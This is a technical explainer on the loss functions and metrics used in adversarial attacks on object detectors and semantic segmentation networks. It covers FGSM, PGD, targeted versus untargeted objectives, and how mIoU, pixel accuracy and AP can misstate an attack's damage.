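# Loss functions for adversarial attacks on object detectors and segmentation networks

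## What detectors and segmentation networks predict and how they are trained

An adversarial attack on a vision model is a small, deliberate change to an image that makes a trained model give a wrong output. The attacker chooses a function of the model's output, then adjusts the pixels to maximise or minimise it. Much of the research concerns image classifiers, which give one label to a whole image. An object detector instead draws a box around each object and names it, and a semantic segmentation network gives a class to every pixel. *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) lists autonomous vehicles, security surveillance and safety-critical inspection among the uses where a fooled model could do harm. This risk is the main reason for measuring how robust these models are.

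An attacker has little choice of loss function for a classifier, because there is only one label to get wrong. A detector can miss an object, mislabel it, put its box in the wrong place or report one that isn't there, and each failure involves a different part of the output. Attackers usually start with the training loss, which developers minimised to fit the model's weights.

### A class for every pixel

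For an image $H$ pixels high and $W$ wide and a list of $C$ classes, a segmentation network outputs $C$ raw scores, called logits, at each pixel $i$. A softmax turns each pixel's logits into probabilities $p_{i,c}$ that sum to one, and the predicted map assigns each pixel its most probable class. Cai, Tan and Asif (2023), in *Ensemble-based Blackbox Attacks on Dense Prediction*, attacked networks on street scenes of 512 by 1,024 pixels with 19 classes. For each image, such a network makes 524,288 classifications and outputs just under ten million logits.

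The usual training loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the reference class, averaged over the pixels:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{seg}}(x,y) = -\frac{1}{HW}\sum_{i=1}^{HW}\log p_{i,y_i}(x)$$

Here $x$ is the image and $y_i$ is the reference class at pixel $i$. A pixel adds about 0.01 to the sum if its reference class has probability 0.99, and about 4.6 if that probability is 0.01. One badly wrong pixel therefore adds as much as about 460 confidently correct ones, and an image with a few terrible pixels can have the same average as one with many mediocre ones. This does little harm in training, but it is a problem for an attacker who wants as many wrong pixels as possible.

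### A short list of boxes, and the long list behind it

A detector's final output is a list whose length varies with the image. Cai and colleagues write it as a $K \times 6$ array, with a class, four box coordinates and a confidence score for each of the $K$ detected objects. The network first fills a fixed number of slots with candidate boxes, most of which lie on background. Later steps discard nearly all of them to produce the list.

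The number of candidate boxes varies widely between designs. The original YOLO detector, introduced in *You Only Look Once* (Redmon, Divvala and colleagues, 2015), predicts 98 per image. The detector in *SSD* (Liu, Anguelov and colleagues, 2015) predicts 8,732 for an image of 300 by 300 pixels. YOLOv3, a later version of YOLO, predicts 120,960 for an image of 1,024 by 1,920 pixels, or three in each of 40,320 grid cells, according to *Uncertainty Estimation in One-Stage Object Detection* (2019). Images in COCO, a standard detection dataset, contain about seven objects on average.

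YOLO and SSD are one-stage detectors, which predict boxes and their classes in a single pass. *Faster R-CNN* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015) introduced a two-stage detector. Its region proposal network first picks out areas likely to contain an object, called proposals, and a second stage classifies each proposal and adjusts its box. All of these detectors except the original YOLO start from anchors (called "default boxes" in SSD), which are reference boxes of preset shapes and sizes that tile the image. The network learns to shift and resize them. *End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers* (Carion, Massa and colleagues, 2020) introduced DETR, which drops the anchors and uses a transformer to predict a fixed-size set of boxes directly.

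### The terms of the detector loss

Nguyen and colleagues give the generic training loss as a weighted combination of classification, objectness and box regression. Objectness is a score for whether a candidate contains any object at all, whatever its class. For $N$ candidates the loss looks like this:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{det}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\lambda_{\text{obj}}\,\ell_{\text{obj}}(o_i^*, o_i) + m_i\big(\lambda_{\text{cls}}\,\ell_{\text{cls}}(c_i^*, p_i) + \lambda_{\text{box}}\,\ell_{\text{box}}(b_i^*, b_i)\big)\Big]$$

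The starred quantities are the reference annotation's values for whether an object is present, its class and its box. The unstarred ones are the network's predicted objectness, class probabilities and box. $m_i$ is 1 if the loss pairs candidate $i$ with a reference object and 0 otherwise, so an unpaired candidate contributes only its objectness term. The $\lambda$s are weights that the developers choose.

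Few detectors match this template exactly. Many use an extra "background" class instead of a separate objectness score, so the class term also covers the empty candidates. *Speed/accuracy trade-offs for modern convolutional object detectors* (2016) therefore uses only two terms, classification and location, in its general anchor-based loss.

| Detector | Classification | Objectness | Box regression |
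|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, proposal stage | none | two-class log loss | smooth L1 |
| Faster R-CNN, second stage | object classes plus background | none | smooth L1 |
| YOLOv3 | binary cross-entropy for each class | logistic score for each box | squared error |
| SSD | softmax over classes plus background | none | smooth L1 |
| DETR | softmax over classes plus "no object" | none | L1 plus generalised IoU |

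The smooth L1 penalty grows quadratically with small errors and linearly with large ones. Generalised IoU measures how well two boxes overlap, regardless of their size.

Faster R-CNN has four loss terms across two stages, while a one-stage detector has no proposal losses to attack. An attack can target the objectness term in YOLOv3 and in the proposal stage of Faster R-CNN. SSD and DETR have no separate objectness term, so the attack has to target the background class instead.

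The weights and sampling rules in these losses were chosen for training, and there is no particular reason to expect them to balance the terms well for an attacker. They address the fact that empty candidates far outnumber the rest. In the original YOLO, gradients from empty cells often overpowered those from cells with objects and could make training diverge early, so the loss multiplies the box term by 5 and the confidence term for empty boxes by 0.5. DETR divides the "no object" term by 10. SSD keeps only the empty candidates with the highest loss, at most three for each matched one, and Faster R-CNN randomly samples 256 anchors per image.

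### Which candidate answers for which object

Before computing the loss, the training code must match candidates with reference objects. The rule for matching them is called the assignment, and it usually uses intersection over union (IoU), the area two regions share divided by the total area they cover together. IoU ranges from 0 for boxes that don't overlap to 1 for identical boxes.

In Faster R-CNN's proposal stage, an anchor is positive if its IoU with some reference box exceeds 0.7 or if it has the highest IoU of any anchor with some reference box. It is negative if its IoU with every reference box is below 0.3, and the loss excludes anchors that are neither. SSD matches each object to the default box that overlaps it most and to any other default box with an overlap above 0.5. *YOLOv3* (Redmon and Farhadi, 2018) assigns only one anchor to each object and ignores the others that overlap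 it by more than 0.5.

These rules compare the reference boxes with the anchors, and neither depends on the pixels, so changing the image does not change the pairing. However, SSD's choice of which empty candidates to keep does depend on the current predictions. Liu and colleagues also set the SSD loss to zero when an image has no matched boxes, so an attack whose target contains no boxes gets no gradient from the unmodified formula.

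The original YOLO and DETR behave differently, since their assignments depend on what the network currently predicts. YOLO gives an object to whichever box in the grid cell has the highest IoU with it at that moment. DETR pads the list of reference objects with "no object" entries until it is as long as the list of predictions, then searches over all one-to-one pairings $\sigma$ for the cheapest:

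$$\hat{\sigma} = \arg\min_{\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathcal{L}_{\text{match}}(y_i,\hat{y}_{\sigma(i)})$$

DETR's matching cost is lower when a prediction gives the right class a high probability and its box fits the object closely. The Hungarian algorithm finds the matching with the lowest total cost, and DETR then computes the loss on the matched pairs. During an attack, the matching can change from one step to the next. If the attacker spoils the prediction matched to a dog, the next matching may pair the dog with another prediction that still fits it well. To raise the loss on that dog permanently, the attacker more or less has to leave no prediction that fits it.

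### Thresholds and non-maximum suppression come after the loss

At test time, the detector reduces thousands of candidate boxes to a few detections. It first applies a confidence threshold. In YOLOv3, as *TOG* (Chow, Liu and colleagues, 2020) describes it, the detector multiplies each candidate's objectness by its highest class probability and drops the candidate if the product is too low. The detector then applies non-maximum suppression (NMS), which keeps the highest-scoring box, discards boxes of the same class that overlap it too much, and repeats with the next remaining box. SSD's published settings are a confidence threshold of 0.01, an NMS overlap threshold of 0.45 and a cap of 200 detections per image.

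The training loss is computed on the candidates before either step, so an attack can change the loss without changing the final boxes. Suppose an SSD candidate gives "person" a probability of 0.9 and an attack lowers it to 0.65. The cross-entropy on that candidate roughly quadruples, from 0.11 to 0.43. But Liu and colleagues drew boxes scoring above 0.6 in their example images, and at that threshold the "person" box would still be drawn.

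NMS can also undo an attack. SSD's assignment rule trains several overlapping boxes to score highly on the same object, and NMS normally keeps only one of them. If an attack lowers that box's score, NMS may keep one of the others instead.

Faster R-CNN also runs NMS in the middle of the network. This step removes proposals whose IoU with a higher-scoring proposal exceeds 0.7, leaving about 2,000 for training the second stage, so the second-stage loss depends on it. Only the final NMS comes after every loss. One of Ren and colleagues' training schemes also treats the proposals as fixed boxes during backpropagation, although their coordinates depend on the image. An attacker who differentiates through an implementation of this scheme gets a gradient that omits this dependence.

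DETR needs no NMS, because one-to-one matching already trains it not to predict the same object twice.

### Moving the image and leaving the weights alone

Training adjusts the weights $\theta$ to make the average loss over a dataset small, $\min_\theta \mathbb{E}\,[\mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x),y)]$. An attack keeps the weights fixed and changes the image instead, either to raise the loss on the correct output or to lower it on a chosen one. Chow and colleagues describe their method as reversing the training process. Both processes can use backpropagation, which computes the derivative of the loss with respect to pixels as well as weights.

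The attacked image is $x' = x + \delta$, where $\delta$ is the perturbation. A budget $\varepsilon$ caps the size of $\delta$, because without a limit an attacker could simply replace the picture. Most work on small perturbations uses the $\ell_\infty$ norm, $\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$, so no pixel value may change by more than $\varepsilon$. Alternatives include the $\ell_2$ norm, the Euclidean length of the whole change, and the $\ell_0$ norm, the number of pixels changed. Chow and colleagues set $\varepsilon$ to 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. Cai and colleagues used 8 for segmentation networks but 10, 20 and 30 for detectors, so success rates for the two tasks aren't directly comparable even within that paper.

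An attack is limited by what the attacker knows about the model as well as by how far the pixels may move. In the white-box setting, the attacker has the model's architecture and weights and can compute gradients through it. In the black-box setting, the attacker can't compute these gradients and has to either send images to the model and observe its outputs, or use a surrogate model whose gradients are available. Nguyen and colleagues add a grey-box setting for attackers with partial knowledge.

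Papers use the labels "white-box" and "black-box" loosely. Chow and colleagues optimise a single perturbation against the victim detector, then add it to any incoming image with almost no further computation. They call this attack black-box because of the second step, but as a test of robustness it is white-box unless the perturbation is tried on a different model.

### IoU, mIoU, AP and mAP

IoU is also a score for segmentation maps. For one class, it is the number of pixels where both the prediction and the reference have that class, divided by the number where at least one does. Mean IoU (mIoU) averages this over the classes.

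Average precision (AP) is the detector's equivalent for a single class. It ranks the predicted boxes by confidence and counts a box as correct if its IoU with a reference object passes a threshold and no higher-ranked box has already been matched to that object. At each point in the ranking, precision is the share of boxes so far that are correct, and recall is the share of reference objects found. AP averages precision over increasing levels of recall, and mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of AP over classes.

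The overlap threshold strongly affects the reported score. The older PASCAL VOC benchmark uses a threshold of 0.5, while COCO averages over thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. Redmon and Farhadi report that YOLOv3 scores 57.9 at the 0.5 threshold and 33.0 under COCO averaging, on the same dataset. Terminology also varies. COCO tables use "AP" for a figure already averaged over classes, while Nguyen and colleagues reserve "mAP" for the average over thresholds. An attack paper's "mAP after attack" therefore means little without the threshold, and even with it, the figure doesn't distinguish missed objects from misclassified ones.

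## Maximising the loss on the correct output, minimising it on a chosen one

An untargeted attack on a model $f$ succeeds when $f(x+\delta) \neq y$, where $y$ is the model's output on the clean image. A targeted attack succeeds when $f(x+\delta) = y^*$, where $y^*$ is an output the attacker has picked. Cai and colleagues start from these two goals, but neither gives the attacker a gradient to follow, because a pixel's predicted class stays the same until it suddenly flips. They therefore substitute the model's training loss $\mathcal{L}$, which changes smoothly, and solve one of two problems:

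$$\text{untargeted:}\quad \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \mathcal{L}(f(x+\delta),\,y) \qquad\qquad \text{targeted:}\quad \min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \mathcal{L}(f(x+\delta),\,y^*)$$

In both problems $x+\delta$ must also be a valid image, with every pixel value between 0 and 1.

An untargeted attack moves the prediction away from the reference output $y$, while a targeted attack moves it towards a chosen reference output $y^*$. Whether a paper writes "max" or "min" means little by itself, since a minus sign turns one into the other. *LipSSD* (2026) writes every detector attack as maximising an attack objective, while Nguyen and colleagues write every one as a minimisation.

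### One step: the fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, derived the simplest attack by treating the loss as a straight line near the clean image. Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. Then

$$\mathcal{L}(f(x+\delta),y) \approx \mathcal{L}(f(x),y) + \sum_j g_j\,\delta_j$$

The $\ell_\infty$ budget limits each $\delta_j$ separately, so the attacker can choose them one at a time. The best choice is $+\varepsilon$ where $g_j$ is positive and $-\varepsilon$ where it is negative:

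$$\delta = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g)$$

This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It raises the approximate loss by $\varepsilon\sum_j |g_j|$, which grows with the number of pixel values even though no value changes by more than $\varepsilon$. A colour image of 512 by 1,024 pixels has about 1.6 million such values. Goodfellow and colleagues used this scaling to explain how a change too small to see can alter the output.

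The sign comes from the choice of norm. Under an $\ell_2$ budget, the best step is the gradient scaled to length $\varepsilon$. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) describes a variant that uses the raw gradient and so doesn't limit how much any single pixel can change.

For logistic regression the straight-line argument is exact. In Goodfellow and colleagues' test on a model that told handwritten 3s from 7s, FGSM raised the error from 1.6% to 99% at $\varepsilon = 0.25$ on a scale from 0 to 1. Deep networks are only roughly linear. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) attacked a classifier on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and found an error rate of about 63% to 69% for every budget from 2 to 32 on the 0-to-255 scale. Making the budget sixteen times larger barely changed the error rate, which suggests that the gradient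 at the clean image is a poor guide to what happens further away.

### Many steps: projected gradient descent

The obvious remedy is to take small steps and recompute the gradient after each one. Projected gradient descent (PGD) does this with a step size $\alpha$ and a projection $\Pi_\varepsilon$:

$$\text{untargeted:}\quad \delta^{t+1} = \Pi_\varepsilon\big(\delta^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_\delta \mathcal{L}(f(x+\delta^t),y))\big)$$

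$$\text{targeted:}\quad \delta^{t+1} = \Pi_\varepsilon\big(\delta^t - \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_\delta \mathcal{L}(f(x+\delta^t),y^*))\big)$$

A step with the plus sign increases the loss on $y$, and a step with the minus sign decreases the loss on $y^*$. The projection returns $\delta$ to the nearest point inside the budget, which for the $\ell_\infty$ norm means clipping each value. With $\varepsilon = 8$, a pixel that starts at 100 has to stay between 92 and 108. If it has reached 107 and the next step adds 2, the projection sets it to 108. A pixel that starts at 252 can only rise to 255, the largest valid value.

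Kurakin and colleagues used a step size of 1 and $\min(\varepsilon+4,\,1.25\varepsilon)$ iterations, which gives ten iterations for $\varepsilon = 8$. In *On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks*, Arnab, Miksik and Torr (2017) applied the same updates and settings to segmentation, with the loss taken over all pixels.

The strongest argument for PGD comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several small images. The runs ended at points far apart but with very similar losses. They conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would find a much higher loss, though isolated higher peaks might exist. Their evidence comes from classifiers that give each image one label, and it concerns the loss rather than the number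 of errors.

In Arnab and colleagues' experiments on street scenes, single-step attacks seemed to beat iterative ones at large budgets, which is a reason for caution about carrying the conjecture over. Any image one step can reach also lies within the iterative attack's budget, so either the iterative attacks stopped short of the best point or their objective didn't track the score. The main comparison can't distinguish these explanations, because the single-step attack was untargeted while the iterative attack had a target class. Halmosi and Jelasity (2023), in *On Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models*, later found that attacks on segmentation models need a large number of iterations.

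The name "PGD" refers to different updates in different papers. *Detecting Adversarial Attacks in Semantic Segmentation via Uncertainty Estimation* (Maag, Resner and Fischer, 2024) describes it as iterative FGSM without the sign function, but the formula in Mądry and colleagues' paper includes it.

### One pixel, two directions

The two updates look like opposites, but they aren't. Consider one pixel and three classes, with logits of 2, 1 and 0. Class 1 is correct, and a targeted attacker wants class 3. The derivative of the cross-entropy with respect to each logit is that class's probability, minus one for the reference class. An attacker who could move the logits directly would push them like this:

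| | Class 1 (correct) | Class 2 | Class 3 (target) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Probability | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| Raise the loss on class 1 | −0.335 | +0.245 | +0.090 |
| Lower the loss on class 3 | −0.665 | −0.245 | +0.910 |

The untargeted and targeted directions are about 60 degrees apart, not opposite. Both lower the correct class's score, but they move the score of class 2, the runner-up, in opposite ways. The untargeted direction raises the wrong classes in proportion to their current probabilities, so class 2 gets nearly three quarters of the total increase. The targeted direction lowers class 2 because it also competes with class 3, the target.

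If the attacker moves the logits in a straight line along each direction, the untargeted attack changes the prediction to class 2 after a distance of 0.73, while the targeted attack needs 1.46 to change it to class 3. This fits Cai and colleagues' remark that targeted attacks are often harder. However, a real attack changes pixels, and each pixel affects the logits at many positions.

It doesn't follow that the untargeted loss is always the better way to cause errors. Kurakin and colleagues attacked an ordinary, undefended classifier with a budget of 16. Iterated ascent on the true label's loss left it with 25.9% accuracy. Iterated descent towards the class the model had rated least likely left it with 0.7%. (Accuracy here only checks the true label, so the second figure doesn't show how often the model gave the target class.)

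Saturation is one plausible reason. When the correct class has a probability very near 1, the gradient of the untargeted loss is almost zero, while that of the targeted loss stays large. Taking the sign of the gradient compensates for its small size, but not if the computer has rounded it to zero. Accuracy under ascent fell only from 31.4% to 25.9% as the budget grew from 2 to 16, about what one would expect if some images gave no usable gradient. Whatever the cause, an attacker who only wants wrong outputs may do better with a target.

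### Ground truth or the model's own prediction

The untargeted problem needs a "correct" output. Cai and colleagues use the model's clean prediction, while Halmosi, Mohos and Jelasity (2024), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation*, use the ground truth (the human annotation). Li and Shafto (2024), in *On Feasibility of Intent Obfuscating Attacks*, point out that either works for a detector, but that an attacker usually won't have the ground truth.

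The ground truth and the clean prediction differ wherever the model was already wrong. Halmosi and colleagues' normally trained PSPNet, a common segmentation network, labels 93.09% of pixels correctly on Cityscapes, a dataset of German street scenes. On an image of 512 by 1,024 pixels, that leaves about 36,000 pixels wrong before any attack. With the ground truth as reference, the attack also raises the loss on those pixels, and the final error count includes mistakes it didn't cause. With the clean prediction as reference, every pixel starts out counted as correct, but any change counts as a success for the attack, even one that fixes a mistake.

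Something similar can happen with a detector. If it misses a real pedestrian in the clean image, a loss that uses the clean prediction as its target treats the candidate boxes around that person as background. Raising the loss pushes those boxes' scores up, so the attack may make the detector find someone it had missed. Li and Shafto avoid much of this by attacking only objects that the detector had found correctly.

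The attacker also has to compute the clean prediction once, at the start, and keep it as the reference. If the code recomputed the reference from the perturbed image at every step, a pixel that had just flipped from road to pavement would get "pavement" as its new reference, and the next step could push it back to road.

Using the true label can also distort a test of a defended model. Kurakin and colleagues trained a classifier on FGSM images and found that it classified FGSM images more accurately than clean ones. They called this label leaking and explained that a single step computed from the true label changes the image so regularly that the model can learn to infer the label from the change. The effect disappeared with iterative attacks and with attacks that didn't use the true label, and they recommend using the model's most likely label instead. However, *Cascade Adversarial Machine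 Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports the same effect without true labels and attributes it to adversarial training itself. Both cases involve single-step attacks, so taking more steps looks safer than changing the label.

Kurakin and colleagues also mention maximising the cross-entropy between the model's full set of probabilities on the clean image and its probabilities on the attacked image. The derivative of this loss with respect to the logits is the difference between the two sets of probabilities, which is zero before the image has changed, so the attack has to start from a random perturbation.

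### Worst damage or smallest change

Both problems so far fix the budget and ask how much damage fits inside it. The older approach fixes the damage and asks how small the perturbation can be:

$$\min_\delta \|\delta\| \quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x+\delta) = y^*,\quad x+\delta \in [0,1]^n$$

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) posed this problem for classifiers. Because the constraint is hard to handle, it minimised $c\,\|\delta\| + \mathcal{L}(f(x+\delta),y^*)$ instead, and searched over the weight $c$ for a solution that produced the chosen label. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) kept the constrained problem and measured the change with three norms. Computation time was an early drawback. Arnab and colleagues said the 2013 method took several minutes per attack, and they used gradient sign steps instead.

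A classifier either gives the chosen label or doesn't, but an attack on a segmentation network needs a threshold for how many wrong pixels count as success. Halmosi and colleagues give 99% as an example. Very small changes to the image can be enough to reach it. Halmosi and Jelasity show a randomly picked image on which a normally trained network got 99.18% of pixels wrong, though no value had changed by more than 0.0011 on the 0-to-1 scale. That is about 0.28 of one grey level, so saving the attacked image as an ordinary 8-bit file would round the changes away.

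A fixed budget can hide differences in robustness between networks. In Halmosi and colleagues' tests with a budget of 8 grey levels, every normally trained network ended at 0.00% accuracy, though the networks could still be ranked by the size of the smallest successful perturbation. But the smallest perturbation that causes 99% error doesn't show how a more robust model performs at a budget of 8, where it might misclassify only half its pixels.

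To compare the two kinds of attack, Halmosi and colleagues shrink any perturbation that exceeds the budget until it fits. This probably disadvantages the smallest-change attacks, because a perturbation that needs 16 grey levels to reach 99% error is halved without being optimised for the smaller budget.

This divide also appears in how researchers judge how hard an attack was. *Can Attack Difficulty Be Characterized Before Optimization?* (2026), which deals with hiding people from detectors, lists success rate, remaining detection confidence, perturbation size, and the number of iterations or queries. An image can look hard to attack by one measure and easy by another.

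### Is making everything vanish a targeted attack?

An attack that removes every box from a detector's output is hard to classify as targeted or untargeted. Chow and colleagues put "targeted" in the name of their vanishing attack. *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens* (2020) likewise classes vanishing, fabrication (reporting objects that aren't there) and mislabelling as targeted, and reserves "untargeted" for attacks that accept any error. Nguyen and colleagues also class vanishing as targeted, with the background class or the absence of a detection as the target. Li and Shafto make the attack targeted by deleting the object from the reference output and minimising the loss on what remains.

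Other papers define targeted attacks differently. In *Object-fabrication Targeted Attack for Object Detection*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2022) write that all existing targeted attacks force a specific wrong label, which excludes vanishing attacks. Cai and colleagues mention vanishing and untargeted attacks together as easier than targeted ones. *DETOUR* (2026), on backdoors planted in a detector during training, uses "targeted disappearance" for hiding one chosen class and "global disappearance" for hiding everything, so removing every box doesn't count as targeted under its terms.

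*Towards Robust Deep Learning with Ensemble Networks and Noisy Layers* (2020) gives a tidier account of targeted and untargeted attacks, at least for classifiers. Every attack aims at a set of acceptable labels, which contains one label if the attack is targeted and every wrong label if it is untargeted. If we extend this to detectors, removing every box is about as targeted as an attack can be, because the only acceptable output is the empty list. Fabricating objects without aiming for a particular one has a huge number of acceptable outputs, so "targeted" seems a poor description of it.

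The loss an attack optimises matters more than the attack's name, because two papers can both report "vanishing" while optimising quite different things. Minimising the loss on an empty list pushes every candidate towards background, except with SSD's unmodified loss, which is zero for an empty list. Maximising the loss on the correct list might also empty the output, but a mislabelled or misplaced box would raise that loss too.

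The same confusion affects Dense Adversary Generation, which *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2017) introduced as an attack on both detectors and segmentation networks. Maag and colleagues list it as a targeted attack, but then run an untargeted version of it alongside the targeted attacks.

### Targets the model can't produce

An attacker can choose any target $y^*$, and the targeted loss will have a gradient for almost all of them, but there may be no image within the budget, or no image at all, that produces $y^*$. For example, if the target for SSD contains two "dog" boxes with an IoU of 0.9, non-maximum suppression would discard one of them, so the final output can never match the target, however low the loss gets.

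Segmentation targets can be inconsistent in a subtler way. Arnab and colleagues followed the convention of aiming at the least likely class, which for segmentation means choosing a target for each pixel separately, so neighbouring targets need not form a plausible scene. Maag and colleagues describe the resulting predictions as unrealistic and completely broken. This hardly matters if the attacker only wants to cause errors, but it makes such targets unsuitable for producing a believable street with the pedestrians gone. Maag and colleagues therefore also test targets taken from a real scene and targets that remove one class.

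One of Halmosi and Jelasity's attacks steers the network's internal features towards those of another image, so it can only use a target map that belongs to a real image. The target therefore describes a possible scene, though the small perturbation budget may still prevent the attack from reaching it.

### A higher loss without more errors

With $C$ classes, a pixel is always classified correctly if its correct class has probability above one half, and always misclassified if that probability is below $1/C$. In terms of cross-entropy, the pixel is certainly right if its loss is below $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ and certainly wrong if its loss is above $\log C$, which is about 2.94 for 19 classes. Between these two thresholds, the prediction can be right or wrong. An attack that raises a pixel's loss from 0.05 to 0.6 doesn't change the predicted class, because the loss is still below $\log 2$.

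Averaging makes this much worse. If 99 of 100 pixels are correct with probability 0.9 and one is wrong, with probability 0.01 on its true class, the average loss is 0.15. An attack that lowers the 0.01 to one in a million and leaves the other pixels unchanged raises the average to 0.24, a 61% increase with no new errors. *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models* (2023) identifies this as the main problem with cross-entropy in segmentation attacks. The loss has no upper limit, and its gradient is largest at pixels that are already wrong, so those pixels can dominate the updates while the correct ones stay correct.

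The targeted loss behaves better because it can't fall below zero. A pixel that misses its target gives the target class a probability of at most one half, so it adds at least 0.69 to the sum. An average loss of 0.07 therefore guarantees that roughly 90% of the pixels show the target class. The untargeted loss has no upper limit, so a single wrong pixel can account for any average, however high.

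## How the success of an attack is measured

An attack optimises a smooth loss, but researchers judge it by a count of wrong pixels, missed objects, false boxes, or images that meet some condition. The choice of count can change how much damage an attack appears to have done, and even which of two attacks appears more damaging.

### Ten wrong pixels, two different scores

The simplest measure for a segmentation network is pixel accuracy, the share of pixels whose predicted class matches the reference. The most common is mean intersection over union (mIoU), which gives every class equal weight however few pixels it covers. Suppose a network correctly labels an image with 90 pixels of class A and 10 of class B. One attack changes the labels of all ten B pixels to A, and another changes the labels of ten A pixels to B. Both attacks reduce pixel accuracy to 90%, but the first reduces mIoU to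 45% and the second to about 69%.

| | All 10 B pixels become A | 10 A pixels become B |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| IoU of A | 90/100 = 0.90 | 80/90 = 0.89 |
| IoU of B | 0/10 = 0 | 10/20 = 0.50 |
| mIoU | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Class-balanced accuracy | 0.50 | 0.94 |

Both attacks cause ten errors, so accuracy is the same. But class B's IoU counts for half of mIoU, and only the first attack reduces it to zero. If A is road and B is pedestrian, the first attack removes a pedestrian, while the second adds a false one beside the real one.

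Attacks on real networks can also leave the same pixel accuracy but different mIoU. In *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models*, Croce, Singh and Hein tested two attacks on a normally trained network with a budget of a quarter of a grey level. Both left 76.6% of pixels correct on PASCAL VOC, but one left an mIoU of 48.0 and the other, which they had designed to lower mIoU, left 40.3. A defence can also look weaker when measured by mIoU than by accuracy. On ADE20K, a dataset of varied scenes, their strongest evaluation at a budget of 4 grey levels cut the accuracy of an adversarially trained network (one trained on attacked images) from 70.5% to 55.5%, a loss of about a fifth. Its mIoU fell from 31.7 to 17.2, a loss of nearly half.

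Papers also differ in which pixels they count. Researchers commonly leave out the background class when they compute test scores, but Croce and colleagues include it because an attacker has no reason to spare background pixels. If accuracy excludes these pixels, it does not fall when an attack makes the network label background as objects.

### Why attackers can't minimise mIoU one image at a time

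The last row of the table, class-balanced accuracy, is the share of correct pixels within each class, averaged over the classes. Croce and colleagues show that mIoU can never exceed it. For class $s$, let $N_s$ be the number of pixels that really belong to the class, $TP_s$ the number of those that the network labels correctly, and $FP_s$ the number of other pixels that it wrongly gives that class. The predicted and reference regions together cover $N_s + FP_s$ pixels, and leaving out $FP_s$ can't make the fraction smaller:

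$$\text{IoU}_s = \frac{TP_s}{N_s + FP_s} \;\le\; \frac{TP_s}{N_s}$$

The right-hand side is the accuracy on that class. Averaging both sides over the $C$ classes gives the bound:

$$\text{mIoU} \;\le\; \frac{1}{C}\sum_{s=1}^{C}\frac{TP_s}{N_s}$$

The bound is close to mIoU when the attack erases a small class (0.45 against 0.50 in the example) and loose when it adds false pixels of that class (0.69 against 0.94). The bound and mIoU are both zero exactly when no pixel is correct, so an attack that drives the bound to zero also drives mIoU to zero. When some pixels are still correct, an attack can lower one without lowering the other by much.

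The bound is useful because finding the attack that lowers mIoU the most would require optimising all the test images together, which is impractical. mIoU is normally computed by adding up the pixel counts over the whole test set before dividing, so the best attack on one image depends on what happened to the others. Suppose a small class has 40 pixels in one image and 60 in another, and a much larger class fills the rest of both images. On the first image, the attacker can either erase 10 of the 40 pixels or add 20 false ones. If the second image is untouched, erasing leaves the small class with an IoU of 90/100 = 0.90 and adding leaves it with 100/120 = 0.83, so adding does more damage. If another attack has already erased all 60 pixels in the second image, erasing leaves 30/100 = 0.30 and adding leaves 40/120 = 0.33, so erasing does more damage.

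Class-balanced accuracy doesn't have this problem, because it splits into a separate sum for each image. A correct pixel of class $s$ contributes in proportion to $1/N_s$, regardless of the predictions for other pixels. In the 90-and-10 example, a B pixel counts nine times as much as an A pixel. Croce and colleagues build a balanced loss on this weighting and take the class sizes from the training images, so that the attack uses no information from the test set. Choosing the most damaging of several finished attacks for each image is straightforward for accuracy but needs an approximate search for mIoU, because mIoU pools pixel counts across images.

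### The pixel success ratio

Accuracy and mIoU are unsuitable for targeted attacks because they compare the prediction with the correct map, not the one the attacker chose. Cai and colleagues use mIoU for their untargeted attacks and a pixel success ratio (PSR) for their targeted ones. PSR is the percentage of pixels in the target region that receive the desired label. If the aim in the earlier example was to turn B into A, the first attack has a PSR of 100%, though 90% of the image is still labelled correctly.

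PSR excludes everything outside the target region. If an attack meant to erase one pedestrian made the network label the entire street "road", its PSR would still be 100%. Showing that an attack changes one object and leaves the rest of the scene alone therefore requires a second measurement on the remaining pixels. The PSR on the clean image is also useful, because the network may have wrongly given some target pixels the desired label even before the attack.

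### AP depends on the order of the boxes

The main result reported for attacks on detectors is usually the drop in mAP between clean and attacked images. *Beyond Vulnerabilities*, a 2025 survey, lists this drop among the common measures for detectors and uses success rate as the main measure for classifiers. AP is an odd measure of damage, though, because it depends on how the boxes rank by confidence, while a deployed detector usually keeps every box above a fixed confidence threshold.

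Suppose an image contains two real objects of one class, and the detector finds them with scores of 0.9 and 0.8. An attack adds 50 false boxes of the same class, each with a score of 0.3. Both correct boxes rank above all the false ones, so precision is 1 at every level of recall and AP is still 1.0. But if the detector keeps all boxes with scores above 0.25, only 2 of its 52 output boxes are right, a precision of under 4%.

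The same 50 boxes would be far more costly at a higher score. At 0.85 they fall between the two real detections and AP drops to about 0.52. At 0.95 they outrank both, and AP drops below 0.04. (Benchmarks pool the ranking over all test images, so in a larger test set even boxes at 0.3 would lower AP a little if some real objects scored less than that.)

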